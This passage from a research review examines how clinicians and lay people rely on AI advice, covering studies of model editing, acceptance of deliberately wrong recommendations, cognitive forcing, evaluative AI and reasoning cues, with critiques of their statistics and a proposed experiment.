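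Participants in the manual group also improved on questions about how the system worked, while the gain in the automated group was not significant. But the two gains did not differ significantly (p = 0.68), so these results aren't good evidence that manual steering teaches people more. Participants didn't use the edited model to make decisions about patients, so the study can't show whether editing it improved reliance.

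Some participants were uneasy about having so much control. One wrote of editing medical data that "incorrect changes can be too risky". Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend version control and a rollback function, so that users can trace changes and undo them. They base this partly on earlier research and do not report that participants asked for these features. They also suggest having a user's colleagues approve changes before they take effect, which seems sensible for a model that several people share.

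### When clinicians can only accept or reject

The studies of interactive systems rarely gave clinicians advice known to be wrong. The pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, October 2026) did, but its participants could only accept or reject the advice. The 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI, which were right in ten cases and deliberately wrong in 11. They made a decision, rated their trust and then learned whether the AI had been right.

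| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 568 (84%) | 374 (50%) |
| Rejected, or no decision recorded | 112 (16%) | 374 (50%) |

Fifty decisions were missing, all from a group with a 45-second limit, and the researchers counted these as rejections. With those decisions excluded, participants accepted 52% of the wrong advice and rejected 13% of the right advice.

The participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They responded appropriately in 66% of cases, whereas accepting every recommendation would have been right in 48% and rejecting every one in 52%. Still, they accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted these less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

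Participants kept accepting wrong AI recommendations even though they received feedback after every case. They accepted 41% of the first wrong recommendations they saw and 51% of the later ones. The increase doesn't show that they became less careful, because the first error may have been easier to spot. But acceptance should have fallen if feedback were enough to teach them to reject wrong advice.

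The study provides a useful baseline for interactive systems, but it can't show that they would do better. It did not include an interactive version for comparison, and participants did not give their own diagnosis first. Most participants were nurses, whose usual work differs from the task, and the researchers did not independently verify participants' qualifications. The AI was also wrong more than half the time, which would be unacceptable in a clinic.

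Specialists also make this kind of mistake. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3% after correct advice and fell by 7% after incorrect advice. If those are percentage points and the rates held elsewhere, advice would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was right more than 70% of the time. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) describes a breast cancer experiment with 28 health professionals, in which high AI confidence scores increased trust but led to over-reliance and less accurate diagnoses.

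Clinicians can also do more than accept or reject advice. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, point out that clinicians may follow part of a recommendation, or respond to a doubtful diagnosis by ordering a test or arranging an early follow-up. A wrong suggestion could even help a patient if it prompted a useful test. They want evaluations to include these later steps instead of stopping when the clinician accepts or rejects the advice. This would suit SepsisLab particularly well, because it is meant to influence which tests clinicians order. Experiments would still need to include wrong advice, since it could also prompt needless tests, which have drawbacks.

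### Mostly trust, seldom calibration

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Only 57 measured trust explicitly, and most of those relied on self-reports.

| How the study measured trust | Studies out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Ratings and other self-reports | 41 |
| Interviews and other qualitative methods | 19 |
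| Behaviour, such as overriding advice | 17 |
| Calibration, such as the rate of appropriate trust | 6 |

The numbers add up to more than 57 because some studies used several methods. Twenty-eight studies reported more trust, confidence or willingness to use the system. Eleven reported favourable changes in behaviour, such as fewer overrides, though fewer overrides are an improvement only if the system's advice was right.

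Another 11 studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and ten reported over-reliance or other harmful effects. Since only six studies used calibration measures, some of the favourable findings must be based on less direct evidence, such as better overall accuracy.

The review covers all kinds of collaboration between clinicians and AI, most of which don't involve correcting or editing a model. It reports positive findings in 121 of the 140 studies, but Strong and colleagues warn against treating this as an estimate of clinical benefit. A positive finding could be anything from a more accurate diagnosis to a favourable opinion of the software, so SMILY and SepsisLab would both count as positive.

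### Time and patient outcomes

Extra interaction need not slow clinicians down much, but the evidence is limited. Total time did not differ significantly with and without AICare, although senior clinicians took slightly longer with it. Some interactions are much slower than others. In SMILY, a typical round of choosing example images took 86 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for moving a slider. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimating gestational age took 19.6 seconds per image with simple explanations and 17.2 without, but the difference was not significant.

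Taking a minute to refine a search may be reasonable for a difficult biopsy but impossible in an emergency room. One emergency physician told Zhang and colleagues that doctors there are already interrupted more than 20 times an hour. Timing a single decision also leaves out other work that the system creates. Strong and colleagues describe clinicians checking outputs, dealing with false alarms, writing down their reasons and explaining the system to colleagues or patients. With the old sepsis alert, nurses had to record a response even when treatment had already begun.

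Much less is known about whether patients benefit. Four of the review's 26 studies of treatment decisions and planning used patient-level clinical outcomes, such as asthma attacks or deaths from sepsis. The evaluations of SMILY, SepsisLab, AICare and the edited diabetes model did not measure patient outcomes.

Better judgement by clinicians may also fail to change a patient's care. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, a randomised experiment with written cases, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues found that a model's predictions helped clinicians estimate patients' survival more accurately. But the clinicians did not change their key decisions about referring patients to palliative care or discussing their wishes for future treatment.

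## Prompting users to think without changing the model

Many of the interactive systems described so far improved people's opinion or knowledge of a model without improving their decisions, possibly because control over a model matters less than the effort people put into the decision. If so, designers could leave the model unchanged and present its advice in a way that prompts people to think before accepting it. In the best-known test of this approach, over-reliance fell but overall accuracy stayed about the same. A more ambitious version, which shows people evidence instead of a recommendation, has had mixed results.

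### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to think it through. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, a pause before a diagnosis and a requirement to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to advice from AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They argue that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is, which the mere presence of explanations can improve.

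In the experiment, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour, choosing each time from about ten options. A simulated AI suggested answers, which were right for 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, which a person could often spot by looking at the plate.

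Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs made people click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. Each participant worked with two designs, with 12 scored meals for each. These are the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove:

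| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Over-reliance fell significantly, from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003). When the whole decision was counted, including the replacement, it fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant change. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. People without AI still did much better than everyone else on the meals the AI got wrong.

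By a rough calculation from these figures, people accepted about 72% of the AI's right suggestions when they saw them immediately and 67% with forcing. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong suggestions grew from about 8 points to 19, so they got better at telling the two apart. But right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so accepting slightly fewer of them cancelled most of the gain from rejecting more wrong ones.

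### Who benefits and who dislikes it

Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and split them into a high half and a low half. With forcing, over-reliance on the first choice fell significantly in the high half, from 77% to 57%. The drop in the low half, from 50% to 37%, was not significant. The researchers warn that forcing may mostly help people who already like to think hard, and so widen the gap between them and everyone else.

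The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. When the AI was wrong, right answers to the first choice rose by 21 points in the high half and 17 points in the low half, both significant gains. The contrast is clearer for the whole decision, where right answers rose from 2% to 11% in the high half and from 3% to 6% in the low half.

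Users also differed in how much they disliked forcing. Participants as a whole found the forcing designs more complex, but their trust and willingness to use the system were not significantly lower. In the high half, both were significantly lower. Average trust in that half was 3.56 out of 5 with forcing and 3.89 without it, while in the low half it was 3.93 either way. So the people who seemed to gain most from forcing also liked it least. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using stricter prompts for people who get less enjoyment from thinking, and prompting only on the few decisions where it is likely to help.

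### Six aids for choosing a meal

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six decision aids. They recruited 108 people online, none with medical expertise in diabetes, and randomly assigned 18 to each aid. Participants chose which of two photographed meals would be better for the blood sugar of someone with type 2 diabetes. They answered each of 20 questions three times: alone, after seeing the AI's choice, and after seeing or using the aid.

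The AI was correct about 77.5% of the time. The paper's counts of answers before and after the AI's suggestion give a RAIR of 0.42 (200 of 481 cases) and an RSR of 0.54 (109 of 203). When people disagreed with the AI, they therefore switched to its answer 42% of the time if it was correct and 46% if it was wrong. Chen and colleagues present this as over-reliance, but people also rejected more than half of the advice that would have corrected them.

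| Aid | What the participant saw or did | Change in accuracy | Reported change in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text explanation | Read the AI's reasons | Improved (p = 0.018) | Slight improvement, not significant |
| Visual explanation | Saw labels on the foods | Not significant (p = 0.673) | Slight improvement, not significant |
| Confidence levels | Saw confidence figures for the AI and for themselves | Improved (p = 0.004) | Improved |
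| "Human feedback" | Typed in how confident they and the AI were | Not significant (p = 0.674) | Roughly stable |
| Reflective questions | Saw questions about the meals | Not significant (p = 0.302) | Improved |
| Performance chart | Compared their own record with the AI's | Not significant (p = 0.092) | Slightly worse, not significant |

The last column matters most for reliance but has the weakest support. Chen and colleagues describe two of the changes in calibration as significant but give no test statistics for any of them. They did test the changes in accuracy, although in one passage they attribute the result for text explanations to visual ones. Those tests compare participants' accuracy with their own accuracy at an earlier step. No group answered a third time without an aid, so some of the improvement may have come from answering again. The groups were also so small that the study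 could reliably detect only large effects.

The confidence levels, which seemed to work best, have another problem. A language model estimated each participant's chance of choosing correctly, and its instructions included the right answer along with the participant's earlier choices, so a low figure could have been a hint that the participant had chosen the wrong meal.

Of the six aids, reflective questions come closest to purely prompting users to think, but the results for them conflict. Chen and colleagues report in one passage that the questions improved calibration, and in another that they worsened it while improving accuracy. They also attribute a significant fall in trust to the questions in the text, but to the performance chart in the results table. The participants' comments are more informative. For two people, the questions worked by revealing a mistake they could see. Both noticed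 that the AI had identified pizza on a plate that had none, and one wanted to pick the other meal as a result.

Typing in a confidence level didn't change the model or its advice, so the "human feedback" result doesn't show that control over a model is unhelpful. Typing it in was another prompt to reflect, and it seems to have come too late for at least one participant, who wrote, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase". People who typed in confidence levels also gave the AI lower ratings for trust and comfort than people who were shown them (4.2 and 5.2 out of 7, p = 0.014). This is one of the comparisons between groups that the researchers did test.

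### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation. He describes two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always gives an opinion about the right decision, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives evidence for and against it, and will do the same for any alternative you raise. Most decision support, he argues, resembles Bluster, even with cognitive forcing.

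Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, resembles Prudence. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system highlights the three most likely without ranking them. The doctor selects one, basal cell carcinoma, and sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine the other two in the same way before deciding.

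A user can't over-rely on a recommendation that doesn't exist, which is part of the argument for not giving one. But a trusting doctor can still go wrong if the system leaves the right diagnosis out of its three or misreads the colour of the lesion.

A better argument is that people need help testing the idea they already have. Miller cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best performers jumped to a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Miller therefore also warns against simply favouring slow thinking, because experts' first guesses are often good and a tool that suppresses them wastes their expertise.

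Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that evaluative AI will probably take more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found some support for these worries. In its experiment, showing participants evidence for and against each option did not improve their decisions, and they engaged with the evidence only superficially.

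Other experiments have had more favorable results. In a nutrition experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, people who saw only the AI's explanations learned more about nutrition than people without AI, but people who saw a recommendation after deciding did not. This suggests that withholding the answer can make people process the information, though learning about nutrition is different from learning when to rely on a model.

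### Feedback on the user's own reasons

Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tested support that starts from what the user has written. Their 21 participants put together a diversified portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old investor, choosing from 31 exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that can be bought and sold like a single share). Each participant used two assistants built on a language model. RecommendAI suggested funds. With ExtendAI, participants first explained what they planned to buy or sell and why, and the assistant then returned their explanation with its comments inserted in bold.

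ExtendAI fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better portfolios, while RecommendAI gave them more new ideas and took less mental effort. People were evenly split on which they preferred, so not everyone shares the dislike of effort that Buçinca and colleagues found.

ExtendAI users wrote out their reasons and also received comments on them, so writing alone might have produced some of the benefit. A group that wrote reasons and then saw ordinary recommendations would have helped to separate the two effects. The task also had no single right answer, so the results can't show whether people rejected bad suggestions more often than good ones.

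Reicherts and colleagues describe an aviation experiment in which pilots who received continuous information, such as constraints at nearby airports, over-relied on the system less than pilots who received a recommended airport. Combining this information with a recommendation led to faster decisions.

### Trauma care with and without recommendations

A doctor treating a badly injured child has little time to explore hypotheses. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether evidence alone is enough in such cases. The 35 participants, nearly all of them doctors, listened to reports on 12 patients based on real cases and decided whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The reports lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had 30 more seconds to finish deciding.

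They had no AI for three patients. For another three, a display collected the important findings as they came up in the report and highlighted abnormal ones. For the other six, the display also gave recommendations at the end of the report, nine of them right and three wrong.

| Comparison | Odds of a right decision | p |
|---|---|---|
| Information only, compared with no AI | 1.26 times as high | 0.33 |
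| Information and recommendations, compared with no AI | 1.80 times as high | 0.01 |
| Information and recommendations, compared with information only | 1.44 times as high | 0.15 |

Only the display with recommendations significantly improved decisions, and neither display slowed people down. These results count somewhat against Miller's argument, but they don't show that the recommendations caused the improvement, because the two displays did not differ significantly.

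The timing of the answers is another reason for doubt. Of the final answers people chose before the end of the report, 64% were right with the fuller display and 55% with information only, even though the two displays had been identical up to that point. Some of this gap arises because the count excludes people who later changed a wrong answer. The rest may be due to chance or to differences between the cases.

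The recommendations acted much like cognitive forcing, since they appeared after most people had answered. One emergency physician found even a wrong recommendation useful "because it forces me to stop and think". But few people changed their minds. When people had answered wrongly and then saw a right recommendation, they corrected their answer in 15 of 66 cases (a RAIR of about 0.23). When they had answered correctly and then saw a wrong recommendation, they kept their answer in 29 of 31 cases (an RSR of 0.94). The lay people choosing meals had a RAIR of 0.42 and an RSR of 0.54.

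These doctors were therefore much more likely to under-rely on advice than to over-rely on it, so a prompt that makes people more sceptical would be the wrong remedy for them. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that forcing can reduce acceptance of advice whether or not the advice is right. Their experiment can't show whether uptake was low because of expertise, time pressure or because the recommendations arrived late. In about a third of cases, participants moved on before the recommendation appeared.

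### How a piece of information changes a plan

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to treat AI advice as something people only accept or reject. They divide an interface into cues, which are separate pieces of information that can each affect a decision differently. Examples are an unusual feature of the patient, a predicted risk, and the number of similar patients who received a particular treatment.

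Researchers built seven interfaces from eight types of cue and asked 25 intensive-care physicians to think aloud while planning treatment for sepsis. Each physician saw four real cases from hospital records, three with an AI interface and one without. The AI compared each case with 100 similar past patients.

Physicians were much more likely to consider a treatment if the screen merely mentioned it. For one man, 12 of the 19 physicians who saw diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) on the screen considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the 12 went on to give them. In four cases, physicians dropped their own plan after seeing that few earlier doctors had chosen it. Showing how rarely a plan was chosen prompts physicians to reconsider it, though an unusual plan isn't necessarily a bad one.

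Another cue led physicians to the opposite of what the AI would have suggested. It flagged a woman's history of heart valve disease, which can make extra fluid dangerous. Four of the five physicians who saw it looked for other signs of heart trouble, decided the problem had resolved, and concluded she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI gave her more than a litre. A measure of agreement would count the four physicians' decisions as rejections of the AI, although its information had shaped them.

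Some interfaces let physicians select a treatment plan and see the risk for similar patients who had received it. This gives users the control Miller wants over which options to examine, without letting them change the model. Several physicians were frustrated when the interface could not produce a result because too few past patients had received the plan they cared about. Physicians also wanted to form their own impression before seeing any cues, a step that other researchers have had to impose through forcing designs.

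Sivaraman and colleagues identified eleven ways cues affected reasoning and showed that information can change a plan, but they did not measure whether the resulting decisions were right.

### Where the two views disagree

Both views predict that more involved users will do better, so a study in which people correct a model and also think harder can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ more clearly when people do only one of the two.

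If effort improves reliance, prompting people to think should help even when they cannot change the model. Buçinca and colleagues found this for one of their two choices, but in other studies more effort often did not help. People who spent most of an hour looking for errors in a hotel-review model relied on it no better afterwards. People who questioned a loan model took about twice as long and over-relied more. Johnson's participants deliberated longer when the stakes were higher but were no more accurate. In the hotel-review and loan experiments, everyone also had to answer before seeing the model's prediction, which is itself a forcing design, and over-reliance was still common.

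In the forecasting experiments, people who could adjust a model's forecasts were more willing to use the model, but they changed the worst forecasts less often than the others. This is evidence against the idea that control over a model's output is enough to improve reliance when nobody prompts people to think. However, these people could change only the forecasts, and someone who retrains a model may learn more about its faults.

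The kind of mistake may explain much of this. Anyone who looks can see that the model missed a bowl of rice, so a pause is enough. The right meal for a diabetic depended on the shares of protein, fat and carbohydrate, which are hard to judge from a photograph even with more thought. This fits the cost-benefit account of checking, in which checking is worth the effort only if it can reveal the mistake. Control over the model should have an advantage over prompting where mistakes follow a pattern that people can discover only by working with the model, such as when a classifier treats "hardware" as a sign of history.

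The views also imply different long-term effects. If a prompt works by making people think at the moment of decision, its benefit should fade when the prompt is removed, unless thinking first has become a habit. Knowledge of a model's faults should last longer, but it may mislead people after an update, as it did for the user who had learned that the old model failed on elderly patients. The habit of answering first would still work after an update because it doesn't depend on the model.

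None of the experiments described here directly compared control over a model with prompted reflection. A test could assign people to four groups: one would correct a model that actually retrains, one would have to answer before seeing the model's advice, one would do both, and one would do neither. Everyone would then judge the same new cases with the same fixed model and no prompts. The model's mistakes should include some that anyone could spot by thinking and others that only someone familiar with the model would expect. A final round with an updated model would show which groups kept their advantage.
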